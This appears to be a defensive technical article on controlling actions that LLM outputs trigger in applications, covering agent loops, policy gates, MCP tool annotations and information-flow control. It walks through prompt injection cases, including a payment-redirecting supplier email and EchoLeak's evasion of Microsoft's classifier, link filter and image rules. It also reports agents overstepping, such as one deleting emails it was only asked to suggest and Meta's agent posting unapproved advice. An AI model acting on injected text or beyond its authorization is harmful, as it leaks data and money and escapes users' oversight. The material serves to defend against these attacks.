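# Controlling actions triggered by model outputs inside software applications

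## How a model's text becomes an action in an application

A large language model is a program that takes text and generates a continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In a plain chat window, a person reads the output and decides whether to act on it. In many business applications, ordinary code now reads the output and acts on it, for example by issuing a refund or updating a customer record. Controlling these actions requires good software engineering. It also requires attention to security, because some of the text that leads to an action may come from strangers.

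A model-backed feature is a part of an application whose behaviour depends on what a language model generates at run time. Its opposite, fixed logic, is code whose developers decided before release how it would respond to a given input and state. Every model-backed feature needs some fixed logic, because a model can only produce text and code has to turn that text into an action such as a payment or an email. Most of the available control over the action lies in that code.

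### From context to effect

The application first assembles a context, which is everything the model receives for one call. The context usually holds the developer's instructions (the "system message"), the user's request, any documents the application has retrieved and the results of earlier steps. It also holds descriptions of tools, which are functions that the model's output may name. Developers work with the context as a list of messages, each with a role. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), who describe the process formally in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, note that the whole list becomes a single string before it goes into the model. The tool descriptions also become part of this text. OpenAI's software inserts them into the system message in a syntax the company has trained the model on, according to its developer guide *Function calling*.

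The model then generates tokens, and code has to determine whether they form an answer in ordinary language or a tool call. A tool call names a function and its arguments in an agreed format, typically in JSON, a plain-text notation for named values. The model generates both in the same way, and only the structure of the text differs. In OpenAI's published format for its open-weight models, for instance, tool calls usually appear on a separately marked channel, where a parser can find them.

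Vendors can force a tool call to follow a set format. OpenAI's "strict mode", for example, makes the arguments conform to the schema that the developer declared, so a field for an amount will hold a number. It does not guarantee that the values are correct, so a correctly formatted account number may still belong to the wrong account.

Next comes the dispatcher, the ordinary code that reads a tool call and runs the named function. It can be very short. The one in OpenAI's guide is a single branching statement that maps one name to a weather lookup and another to a function that sends email, and raises an error for any name it does not recognise. The function's result goes back into the context as a further message, and the application calls the model again. This cycle is the agent loop:

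```
context = [instructions, user_request]
repeat:
    output = model(context, tool_descriptions)
    append output to context
    if output is an answer:
        show it to the user and stop
    for each tool call (name, arguments) in output:
        if not permitted(name, arguments): stop    # the application decides
        result = dispatch(name, arguments)         # the effect happens here
        append result to context
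```

The inner `for` is there because one output can contain several calls. OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will.

Costa and colleagues write the same loop in mathematical form, and the types of the two main functions are worth a look:

```
model:  Msg* × F*   →  ToolCall F str*  |  Assistant str
tool:   D × str*    →  D × str
```

The model takes a list of messages and a list of tool definitions, and returns either a tool call or an answer. A tool takes text arguments and the current state of the datastore *D* (everything that tools can read or write), and returns a new state and a text result. *D* is neither an input nor an output of the model, so whatever the model outputs, a bank record changes only when the loop runs a tool.

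An effect is a change outside the model's context, or a disclosure to someone, that results from an output. Disclosures are easy to overlook. Costa and colleagues give the example of a web search, which seems only to read information but may update the visited site's analytics, which an outsider can see.

### The application decides whether a call runs

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own", and Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* likewise explains that the model returns a structured request and the developer's code runs the function. A tool call is therefore a proposal, which the application may run, change, refuse or first send to a person for review.

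The application may also run every requested call without checking it. The basic loop that Costa and colleagues describe works this way and has no `permitted` line. Their secured version checks the proposed action against a written policy and aborts if the action fails. Code that does this is called a policy gate.

How much the application decides depends a good deal on which convenience features its developer has switched on. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* recommends Tool Runner, a component that manages the whole exchange automatically, and suggests manual handling for developers who need custom control over execution. Some tools bypass the application's own dispatcher entirely. Anthropic runs web searches and code execution on its own servers, and the work is usually complete by the time the application receives the response. OpenAI's *MCP connections* describes a similar arrangement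 for tools that other companies publish through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and outside services. OpenAI's service finds the tools, calls them and passes the results back, and the application "does not need to handle each call".

In these arrangements the developer still decides, but in advance and in a configuration file, so defaults matter, and they are inconsistent. When a developer connects an MCP server through OpenAI's general programming interface, OpenAI by default asks for approval before it shares any data with that server, and each approval covers one call. In the company's JavaScript toolkit for agents, according to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the approval setting for the same kind of hosted tool defaults to "never". A team that moves from the programming interface to the toolkit and keeps the default setting therefore loses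 the approval step.

### An assistant that reads supplier mail

One example is an accounting application with an assistant for the people who pay the bills. The assistant reads mail from suppliers, summarises it, drafts replies, changes suppliers' bank details and schedules payments. Summarising needs no tool, since a summary is just an answer. The developers have supplied four tools for the other tasks: `read_mail`, `save_draft`, `update_bank_details` and `schedule_payment`.

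A clerk types a request to go through the new supplier mail. The model's first output is a call to `read_mail`, the dispatcher runs it, and the text of the messages enters the context. One message is from a regular supplier with an open invoice for 4,200 euros. The supplier writes that it has changed banks and asks the company to enter the new account before paying.

On the second pass, the model may generate a summary, in which case the loop ends and the clerk reads that a supplier has asked for a change of account. It may instead generate a call to `save_draft` with a polite reply. Or it may generate two calls at once, `update_bank_details` with the new account number and `schedule_payment` for 4,200 euros. All of these outputs are strings of similar length, but the dispatcher handles them differently. In the last case, it sends money to an account that nobody at the company has checked.

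Criminals were sending emails like this long before models were connected to inboxes. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* explains that in business email compromise, criminals take over or imitate a supplier's or executive's account to redirect payments or change bank details. Small businesses are frequent targets because they tend to approve such changes by email without independent verification. An assistant with the two payment tools automates this unverified approval.

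Fixed logic can also do the same job. Suppose the company gives its suppliers a web form instead. A supplier logs in, enters its supplier number, the invoice number and the new account, and may add a remark. The program then applies a matching rule that the developers wrote before release. It accepts the new account only if the supplier number belongs to the login and the name on the account matches the registered company name. It schedules the payment only if the invoice number and amount match an approved order. It sends anything else to a clerk.

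| | Form with a matching rule | Assistant that reads mail |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Each value comes from a known field that a logged-in supplier filled in | The account number may come from any text in the context, and the tool call does not show which |
| Prompt handling | There is no prompt; the program stores the remark and never interprets it | Developer's instructions, clerk's request and supplier's mail reach the model in one string |
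| Access scope | The two operations that the developers wrote into the form | Everything that the credentials behind the four tools can reach, in any order |
| Logging | The input and the rule together explain the result | A log can hold the input and the output, but no written rule connects them |

A thief with the supplier's password and an account in a similar name may well get past the form. But the developers can read the form's rule, test it and work out beforehand which inputs it accepts. Writing a persuasive remark won't help a thief get past that rule, though it might be enough to get past the assistant.

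### Prompt injection and plain error

Prompt injection is text in the context that makes the model do what the text's author wants instead of what the user or developer asked. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In that attack, a visitor submits text that a careless program pastes into a database command, and the database executes the text as part of the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. They can't do the same with a model, because instructions and data arrive in its context as a single string.

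Some researchers distinguish "direct" injection, where the user is the attacker, from "indirect" injection, where the attacker plants text in a document or web page that the application later retrieves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat both as one class. The attacker may aim to trigger a tool, extract confidential data, distort what the model tells the user or run up costs. The first two are the most serious for an application with tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues define a "consequential action" as one that can harm the system or its surroundings, at a minimum by breaking the system's integrity or confidentiality. Changing a supplier's bank details is a consequential action in this sense.

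Attackers already write phishing emails to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found such emails. Later that month Sublime Security, which sells email protection, published its analysis of an invoice fraud campaign that also targeted both. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes the messages as invoices for about 88,000 dollars, sent mostly to financial controllers, with invented reply chains and a 10% discount about to expire. They also contained an instruction in white one-pixel type, written in Unicode characters that do not show on a screen, so a model could read text that the recipient could not see. These reports show that attackers are trying this method, but not how often it succeeds.

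Instructions can reach a model through channels other than email. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, report a test on the assistant of a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer two cents and put their instructions in the transfer's description field, which anyone who can send the customer money can fill in. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, the description entered its context, and the assistant could then deliver a convincing phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme's company sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in the finding, but the mechanism is easy to follow.

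The 4,200-euro mail is hard to classify under the definition because it is a polite, plainly worded request that need not contain any trick. If the clerk asked only for a summary and the model's output changes the account anyway, the mail has worked as a prompt injection. But if the clerk told the assistant to carry out whatever suppliers requested, the assistant followed its instructions and this is ordinary fraud. The mail's wording is the same in both cases, which is a reason to expect less of any filter that looks for suspicious wording.

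Damage can also happen without an attacker. Costa and colleagues point out that even when all the data is trustworthy, models can misread the user's intention or generate unnecessary calls, and the consequences can be similar. For example, a genuine supplier might send an email with its old and new account numbers and say that the change takes effect in January. A model that confuses the numbers or overlooks the date produces a tool call as well-formed as the thief's, and the dispatcher runs it. Screening the email for malice would find nothing, but checking the proposed action might catch both the mistake and the theft.

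### Two principles from 1975

Computer security had rules for limiting what a program can do wrong long before language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles in its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, and two of them apply directly to the agent loop.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it is that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", so they had mistakes in mind as well as attacks. Their paper opens with the example of an airline where a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but may not print the passenger list. By the same reasoning, an assistant that only summarises supplier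 mail should have credentials that only let it read mail. Giving a feature more tools or permissions than its task needs is now called excessive agency.

The principle applies to arguments as well as to tools. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values that the application already has. In its example, the order number is known from an earlier menu, so the refund function takes no parameters and the code supplies the number. In the accounting example, `schedule_payment` could take only an invoice number, with code looking up the amount and the supplier's account in the company's own records. The model could then not specify an amount or an account when scheduling a payment. This is an improvement, but privileges have to be judged in combination, because if the assistant keeps `update_bank_details`, one call can change the account on record and the next can pay the new account.

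Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder include accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and they are wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. In the agent loop, the natural place for the check is the `permitted` line, immediately before dispatch and separately for each call. Checking only when the clerk logs in is not enough, because the supplier's mail enters the context after that.

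Saltzer and Schroeder add that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, a requirement the loop meets poorly. The dispatcher can identify a call as coming from the model on behalf of a logged-in clerk, but it can't determine whether the clerk's words or the supplier's led to the call unless the application gives its data machine-readable labels showing how far each piece is trusted. Tools that run on a vendor's servers present a more basic problem, because calls to them may never pass through the application's dispatcher. For these tools, the developer has to rely on any approval settings the vendor offers, restrict the list of tools beforehand, or do without the tool.

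## Advisory output and output that acts

A developer who wants to check every effect before it happens first has to identify which outputs have effects. Checking only tool calls would miss some effects, because an ordinary answer can also carry data out of a company. It would also cover many calls that do nothing important. It helps to sort outputs by who decides whether the effect happens.

An output is advisory for a particular effect if that effect occurs only when someone able to judge and refuse the output decides to bring it about, and acting if the application produces the effect without such a decision. The same output can be advisory for one effect and acting for another. Suppose an accounting assistant's summary of supplier mail appears on a clerk's screen, and the application also emails a copy to an outside bookkeeper. The summary is advisory for the payment, because the clerk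 still decides whether to pay. It is acting for the disclosure to the bookkeeper, because the developer who set up the copying never saw this summary.

Whether an output is advisory or acts depends on what the application does with it, not on its wording. The sentence "the supplier may have a new account" acts if a script picks out the account number and saves it. A call to `update_bank_details` is advisory if the application only displays it as a proposal, showing the old and new accounts with buttons to accept or reject it. The same tool can therefore be advisory in one product and acting in another. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification of how MCP servers offer tools, recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call. It does not prescribe how users interact with tools, so each application's developers decide. A feature's name is also an unreliable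 guide. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an agent that deletes several emails when its user has asked it only to suggest emails for deletion.

Output that goes through a policy gate is still acting output, not advisory output. The gate can block a call, but only on grounds that its developers wrote down beforehand, and a call that passes takes effect without human review. Policy gates are often a good control on acting output.

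### Three questions to ask of each output

1. Does producing, showing or storing the output change or disclose anything?
2. If a person stands between the output and the effect, can they see the effect, judge it and refuse it?
3. Will another program or model later read the output as input?

Output acts if producing, showing or storing it is enough to cause the effect. When a person stands between the output and the effect, the output is advisory only if that person can see what will happen, judge whether it should, and stop it. When another program or model reads the output, the developer has to ask the same questions about what that program or model produces.

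The test is to trace every path, direct or indirect, from the output to its effects. The output is advisory for an effect if every path to that effect passes through a person who can see, judge and refuse it. If even one path bypasses that person, the output acts. For example, a clerk may carefully approve each bank change on screen, but the output still acts if a nightly job copies the unapproved proposals into the payment system.

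Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' term "consequential action" concerns harm, which is separate from whether an output is advisory or acting. Changing a supplier's bank details is consequential even if a clerk makes the decision, while looking up today's exchange rate is acting but usually harmless. Developers need both distinctions because outputs that are both acting and consequential most need controls.

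Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also look beyond tool calls. Their guiding principle is that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They add that the model's outputs should pose no downstream risk, giving as examples links that leak data and text that manipulates an agent's later behaviour. The first example corresponds to the question about showing an output, and the second to the question about later readers.

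Two of their case studies have no dangerous tools but still pose problems. The first is a shopping feature that summarises product reviews, where a planted review can contain an instruction to recommend a particular product. The shopper still decides what to buy and can check any reviews the feature cites, but can't learn from those citations why other products are missing. The second is an assistant that ranks résumés and gives a recruiter the best few. The ranking is advisory for invitations, because the recruiter can read those résumés and turn any of them down, but it determines the rejections if nobody opens the résumés below the cut-off.

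### An answer that leaks data when it appears

In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's email and files, could not send email on its own, but researchers at Aim Security found a way to make it pass internal data to an outsider. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack.

The attacker sends an employee a normal-looking email. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work, and the application retrieves the email along with internal documents. The email contains instructions to put the most sensitive details from the context into a web address, include that address in the answer, and not mention the email. The employee therefore has no clue to the source of the odd answer.

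Microsoft had three safeguards in the way, and each had a gap:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions. The attacker worded them as a request to the human recipient, and the classifier missed them.
- A filter removed outside links from answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, but not the variant that puts the address on a separate line.
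- A browser rule limited the sites from which the page could load images. One permitted site was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it.

When the answer contained a link, the employee had to click it before the data left, but when it contained an image, the browser requested the image's address as soon as the answer appeared. That request sent the secret in the address to the attacker's server, and the employee saw what looked like a broken image.

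The image version is output that acts, because showing the answer discloses the data. The link version also acts, though less obviously, since the employee is free not to click. The employee sees the words "this document" and has no reason to suspect that the address behind them contains company secrets, so they can't make an informed decision about disclosing them.

Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. The programmer Simon Willison describes it as an extended variant of link-based leaks already seen in "a dozen different products". Code that strips or escapes links and images before display blocks much of this route, but developers will add it only if they recognise that displaying an answer can trigger an action.

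### Searches, drafts and notes

A web search sends data out as well as reading it, because the query goes to whoever runs the search service. If the assistant looks up a supplier with the words "unpaid invoice 4,200 euros new bank account", the query reveals something about the supplier's business and its customer's to an outside company. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates tools into three groups: those that take consequential actions, those that send data out, and the rest, which are the only tools that may always run.

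Simpler schemes divide tools into read-only ones and others. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor makes read-only calls automatically and asks the user to approve the rest. Under such a rule, a search that counts as read-only sends its query before anyone has seen it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call because those inputs can leak data, either maliciously or accidentally.

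A draft reply is usually a clear case of advisory output, as long as a person has to press "send". Some applications might instead send a draft after ten minutes unless the user cancels. The draft is then output that acts, because if the user is at lunch, the email goes out without anyone having decided to send it, even though the user could have cancelled it.

A draft held for approval can still have effects that the reviewer doesn't see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a manipulated assistant could encode sensitive information in a reply using non-printing characters. When the clerk reads and approves the message, the hidden data is sent with it. Unless the application removes such characters or makes them visible, only the visible text is advisory, because the clerk can't review the rest before it takes effect.

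Notes that an assistant saves for later calls are easy to overlook because they have no visible effect at first. Say a fraudulent email leads the assistant to store the line "new account for this supplier confirmed by phone". Two weeks later, a clerk asks it to pay the supplier's latest invoice, and the application puts the note into the context without the email. The model now has what looks like the company's own record of a check that nobody made. Saving the note was already an action because it changed a store outside the context, but the more serious effect comes when a later call uses the note.

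### When people always follow the output

A person may be formally free to reject an output but never do so. European judges considered this situation in a case about credit scores that did not involve language models. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to make their payments and passes the score to banks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that affect people legally or in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA argued that it made no such decisions, because any harm to an applicant came from the lender's independent decision.

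The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). According to the National Law Review's summary, the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Treating the score as mere preparation and only the bank's step as a decision would therefore leave a gap in applicants' legal protection. The Court sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which, according to the law firm Michalsons, had to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

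The legal question is narrower than the engineering one because it covers only personal data and significant effects on individuals. A change to a limited company's bank account would normally fall outside it, but the same reasoning applies well to the engineering question. If staff approve everything scored green and reject everything scored red, the score determines the outcome and the staff only carry it out.

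This makes the test harder to apply, because the answer depends on what people do as well as on the software. That answer can change without a new software release, for instance when a manager cuts the time allowed for each case. How often staff depart from the score is useful to know but ambiguous. They might agree with it 99% of the time because it is nearly always right or because they have stopped checking it. To find out which, a company could test whether staff see the facts behind the score, whether they have authority to override it, and how they respond to a few deliberately wrong scores.

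In an incident at Meta, an agent's output was both an unapproved action and advice that a person followed. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reports that an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from a colleague on an internal forum, and the agent posted its advice there without the engineer's approval. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (March 2026) reports that the colleague then acted on the advice, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

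Meta told reporters that no user data was mishandled. In Futurism's *Panic Stations*, a spokesperson also stressed that the agent made no technical changes itself and that a footer marked the reply as automated. These points are relevant, but they don't establish that anyone could judge the output before it took effect. The posting was a case of output that acts, because the engineer had no chance to read the reply and hold it back. The data was exposed only after a person followed the advice, knowing it came from a machine. It is doubtful that this person could judge the advice, since people ask technical questions when they don't know the answer, and the advice was inaccurate. The footer didn't help readers foresee what would happen if they followed the advice. According to Privacy Guides, other security problems also made the incident more severe, so the forum post doesn't account for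 all of it.

### Read-only and destructive marks on tools

If tools came with reliable descriptions of their effects, an application could sort many of its outputs automatically. MCP has a modest version of this. A server that offers tools can attach annotations to each one, and Model Context Protocol's schema defines four that describe behaviour:

| Annotation | What "true" means | Value if missing |
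|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, and not only add things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true |

By default, an application should cautiously assume that a tool without annotations may modify and destroy things, have a further effect each time it runs, and interact with external systems. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) writes that applications can use the annotations to skip confirmation for a read-only tool, warn before running a destructive one, retry an idempotent one after a failure, and check more closely what an open-world one returns.

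All four annotations are hints written by the server's own developers, and nothing in the protocol prevents a server from marking a tool as read-only and then deleting files when the tool runs. The specification therefore requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When developers first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how an application could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". The project decided to let each application choose how much weight to give the hints, based on what it knows about the server.

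Accurate annotations can also mislead. In the accounting example, `schedule_payment` adds an entry to a list of payments and overwrites nothing. Its developers could correctly set `destructiveHint` to false, and an application that warns only about destructive tools would then send 4,200 euros without a warning. A search tool can be correctly marked read-only even though its queries send private data elsewhere. The specification's examples include a tool that runs any SQL database command. One command might read a table and the next might delete it, but the same annotations cover both.

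The March post uses Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can leak data, even if each tool looks harmless by itself. Only the application can keep track of the whole combination. A mark on `search_emails` can't show which other tools the user has connected, and the server that provides the tool can't either, because it receives only the requests sent to it. In July the protocol also dropped its built-in sessions, and each request now travels on its own (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

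In March the project also found that many servers had no annotations, that no application displayed them in its approval prompts, and that most applications treated installing a server as a sufficient sign of trust. Model Context Protocol's interest group on the subject lists six proposals for changing the annotations. It is also considering annotations on a tool's results and annotations that software evaluates while a tool runs, which might help with the database tool. In the meantime the project advises developers to use the hints for the user interface and rely on deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network rules, for guarantees, which seems right. For an application's inventory, a hint from a trusted supplier is a reasonable first guess at what a tool does, which a developer should then check against the tool's code or permissions.

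### How advice turns into action

Features rarely start out with the ability to pay suppliers. The accounting assistant, for example, might at first only read and summarize the mail, while the clerk does everything else.

After a few months, the clerks want the assistant to check suppliers against public company registers, so an administrator adds a web search connector. The summaries look the same, but text from a supplier's mail can now influence the queries the assistant sends to an outside service, and those queries can disclose information.

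Next, the product team adds proposed changes to bank details, each with an accept button. The clerks accept nearly all of them and complain about the clicking, so the team introduces a setting called "apply automatically for known suppliers". The model's output stays the same, but with the setting on, clerks can no longer refuse changes for known suppliers before they take effect. The fraudulent email comes from a known supplier's address, so the setting covers the change it requests.

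The third change happens outside the product. Someone in finance is tired of copying account numbers by hand and writes a short script that reads the assistant's weekly summary and loads anything formatted like an account number into the payment system. The assistant's developers may never hear about it. Their tests still pass, and their documentation still describes the feature as advisory.

In each case the model and its instructions stayed the same, so a review that runs only when the model changes would miss all of them. Changing libraries can have the same result, as with OpenAI's differing approval defaults. With connectors, an MCP server's list of tools may also change over time. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that servers notify applications of changes, but only applications that have asked for notifications receive them. If an application passes every new tool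 straight to the model, a tool supplier can turn a feature that only reads into one that writes, without any release by the application's developers.

Separating reading from writing in the architecture can make drift visible. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent software, gives GitHub's agentic workflows as an example. In these workflows, the MCP server is read-only, a separate job with its own permissions handles all writes, and a list at the gateway determines which tools an agent can see. Giving such a feature write access means changing that job or that list, and someone is likely to notice. This separation does not catch the finance department's script, which can read a summary without permission from the assistant.

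### Listing every output and where it goes

The script would turn up in a list of everywhere the summaries go. Willison (2025) describes a related exercise from the developer Tim Kellogg, who labels every data input and every tool by colour. Red means that it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue means that it can take a critical action. The agent then has to avoid mixing the two. This is quick and catches many dangerous combinations, but plain answers are neither inputs nor tools, and EchoLeak worked through a plain answer. An inventory of outputs fills that gap:

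1. List each kind of output the model can produce. Include ordinary answers, each tool call and anything the application saves for later calls.
2. For each output, write down every place it goes, including notifications, exports, shared folders and other companies' servers.
3. For each place, write down what can happen as a result. Include what happens if the output leaves something out.
4. Put the three questions to each effect. If another program or model reads the output, add whatever that reader produces as new rows.

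For the assistant that reads supplier mail, with its four tools and no automatic settings beyond the basic loop, the list might look like this:

| Output | Where it goes | Possible effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to `read_mail` | Mail server | Messages change to "read", and a colleague skips them | Acting |
| Summary | Clerk's screen | The clerk changes an account or makes a payment | Advisory, if the clerk can open the original mail |
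| Summary | Clerk's screen | An invoice goes unpaid because the summary leaves it out | Acting |
| Summary | Clerk's browser | The browser loads an image from an address in the text | Acting |
| Call to `save_draft` | Drafts folder | The supplier receives a reply | Advisory, if only the clerk can send it |
| Call to `update_bank_details` | Supplier record | Later payments go to the new account | Acting |
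| Call to `schedule_payment` | Payment system | Money leaves on the due date | Acting, even if a clerk could cancel in time |

A list of tool calls alone would not have included any of the three summary rows. Two of them are easy to fix. The application can refuse to load remote images, and it can show the clerk how many messages arrived and which ones the summary covers. The `read_mail` row is more of a nuisance than a danger, and leaving messages marked as unread solves it.

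The payment system is fixed logic that reads the supplier record every time it pays an invoice, so one wrong call to `update_bank_details` sends every future payment meant for that supplier to the wrong account until somebody notices. This includes payments that the clerk enters by hand and checks carefully. Turning this call into a proposal would help more than adding a confirmation to `schedule_payment`, where the clerk might see only the supplier's name and the correct amount.

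People listing where a model's output goes can forget copies and exports, so the list is worth testing. A developer can put a made-up word into a test email, run the assistant on it, and search the company's systems for the word a day later. It may appear in a notification, a reporting database or the input of a script that nobody mentioned. The search can miss places, since a model may drop the word when it summarises, and a monthly job will not have run yet. Including a made-up account number also helps, because models tend to copy numbers exactly and a finance script would look for an account number. The test should run in an environment where it cannot trigger a real payment.

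## Where the data behind an action comes from

Searching for a made-up word shows where a model's output ends up. To decide whether a particular call should run, an application also has to trace the account number in the call back to whoever supplied it.

When the logic is fixed, a developer can find the source of every value in every payment by reading the code behind the supplier form. The remark field can't affect the account number, because no code connects them.

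A model computes each token from the whole context, so any output may depend on any input. Suppose the context holds a clerk's request and forty emails, and the model generates a call to `update_bank_details`. The account number may match a number in one of the emails, which is a good clue to its source. But the match doesn't show why the model called the tool, and a sentence in a different email may have prompted the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as from content. For instance, an injected sentence could make the model pay a genuine account that belongs to the wrong supplier.

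Some researchers try to work out which inputs influenced a model's output. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. But in their own system, they cautiously assume that everything in the context influenced the output.

### Labels, joins and two policies

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, turns that assumption into a rule that code can apply. The application labels every piece of data. The integrity part of the label records whether the data is trusted, meaning no outsider could have written or altered it. The confidentiality part lists who may read it.

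Data derived from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels, called the join and written ⊔. For readers, the join is the intersection of the lists. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both:

```
{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D}  =  {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D}  =  {B, C}
```

A model's output may depend on anything in its context, so its label is the join of all the labels there. For integrity, this means that a single untrusted source makes the output untrusted. Security researchers say that untrusted data "taints" the context.

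Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has emailed Alex to ask about them. Once the assistant has read both emails, its replies carry the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco anything on its own. It could have replied to Marco if Priya had copied him on her email.

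Before each call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues define two policies, which Kolluri and colleagues call "trusted action" and "permitted flow":

- Trusted action allows a call only if the decision to make it arose in a trusted context. The developer can require trusted labels on the arguments too.
- Permitted flow allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient may read that data.

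Kolluri and colleagues apply the trusted action policy to tools that take consequential actions. For tools that send data out, they accept either policy, because a user may want to share a private document with someone new, and in a trusted context no outsider's text can have prompted the call.

The accounting assistant shows how the computation works. The clerk's request is trusted and contains nothing secret. The supplier's mail is untrusted, and its readers are the clerk and the supplier. Suppose the developers have also added a tool that sends replies:

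```
clerk's request              (trusted,   everyone)
mail from supplier S         (untrusted, {clerk, S})
context after read_mail      (untrusted, {clerk, S})

update_bank_details(S, new account)   context untrusted       → block
schedule_payment(invoice)             context untrusted       → block
send_reply(to: S)                     S is in {clerk, S}      → allow
```

If the assistant then reads mail from another supplier, R, the set of permitted readers shrinks to {clerk, S} ∩ {clerk, R} = {clerk}, and the reply to S no longer passes the check either. An assistant that reads the whole inbox in one session soon can't write to anyone without review.

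The result would be the same if the supplier's email were genuine. The labels record only that an outsider wrote it, so the application blocks legitimate account changes as well as fraudulent ones and has to refer both to a person.

These policies still allow a narrow kind of leak. Costa and colleagues prove that the labels control direct flows of data, but an observer can still learn something from which calls an agent makes. If the assistant looks up a supplier on a public website only when a payment is overdue, the website's operator could infer from the visit that a payment is late. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost any outward call after a confidential read, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

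### What FIDES achieved in 2025

Costa and colleagues built these checks into an agent called FIDES and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. They used 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals, pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The attack text was written as if the attacker knew the agent's tools. Most tests used GPT-4o, and others used o1, an early reasoning model.

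Without label checks, the basic agent loop carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. With the checks, neither the basic loop nor FIDES did so once. FIDES's own contribution was to complete more tasks under the checks, by hiding untrusted values from the planning model until it needed them. The percentages below are tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
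|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop, no checks, GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic loop with checks, GPT-4o | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks, GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| FIDES with checks, o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic loop with checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1. Many of the remaining failures in banking were intended, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

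The result of zero successful attacks depends on how the researchers set up the test. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. This made the labels correct by construction, so the test shows only that the mechanism works when the labels are correct. The researchers also corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand, because it counted some attacks as successful even though the policy had stopped the call. They did not try to stop attacks that change only the wording of an answer, such as an instruction to recommend a particular destination.

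The version of the trusted action policy used in these tests checked the decision to call a tool but ignored the labels of the arguments, even for tools that send money. If the clerk types "enter the new account the supplier has sent", the decision counts as trusted because it comes from the clerk, and the call runs even if the account number is a hidden, untrusted value from the thief's mail. For bank details, the policy should also require a trusted account number, which would block this call.

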